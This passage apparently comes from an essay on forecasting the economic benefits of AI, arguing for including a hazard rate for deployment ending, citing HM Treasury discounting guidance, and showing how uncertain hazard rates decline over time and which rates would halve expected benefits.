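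Leaving out the hazard rate doesn't avoid guessing, because a forecast without one gives the same answer as a forecast with a rate of zero, and zero is harder to defend than most other rates. Omitting the rate also ignores less dramatic ways deployment could end, such as a lasting government ban, which guesses about extinction don't cover.

Governments already include such guesses in routine work. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) tells British officials to reduce future costs and benefits by 3.5 percent a year when they assess public projects. One percentage point of that allows for catastrophic risk, meaning unpredictable events that project appraisals normally leave out. This allowance covers natural disasters and some general economic risk, so it is a precedent for using a rough figure but not evidence about AI.

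HM Treasury also lowers the discount rate to 3 percent after year 30 and to 2.5 percent after year 75, because it is unsure of the right values. An uncertain hazard should decline over time for the same reason. Someone who thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1 or 20 percent a year starts with an average of 10.5 percent. If deployment lasts ten years, the lower hazard looks far more likely, and the average falls to 3 percent. A forecaster should average the chances of survival under the two hazards, because applying the initial 10.5 percent to every year would reduce late benefits too much. This works only if the hazard is constant but unknown, which is doubtful for AI that keeps improving.

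Forecasters can also work out which hazard rate would change their conclusion instead of choosing one, much as Jones solves for the highest acceptable risk. In the ten-year example, the hazard rate that halves the expected benefit is about 13 percent a year if benefits are equal, 10 percent if they rise in equal steps and 7.5 percent if they double every year. A reader who is confident that the true rate is below 1 percent can use the conditional estimate almost unchanged, as long as an interruption would remove AI's benefits without reducing ordinary output.
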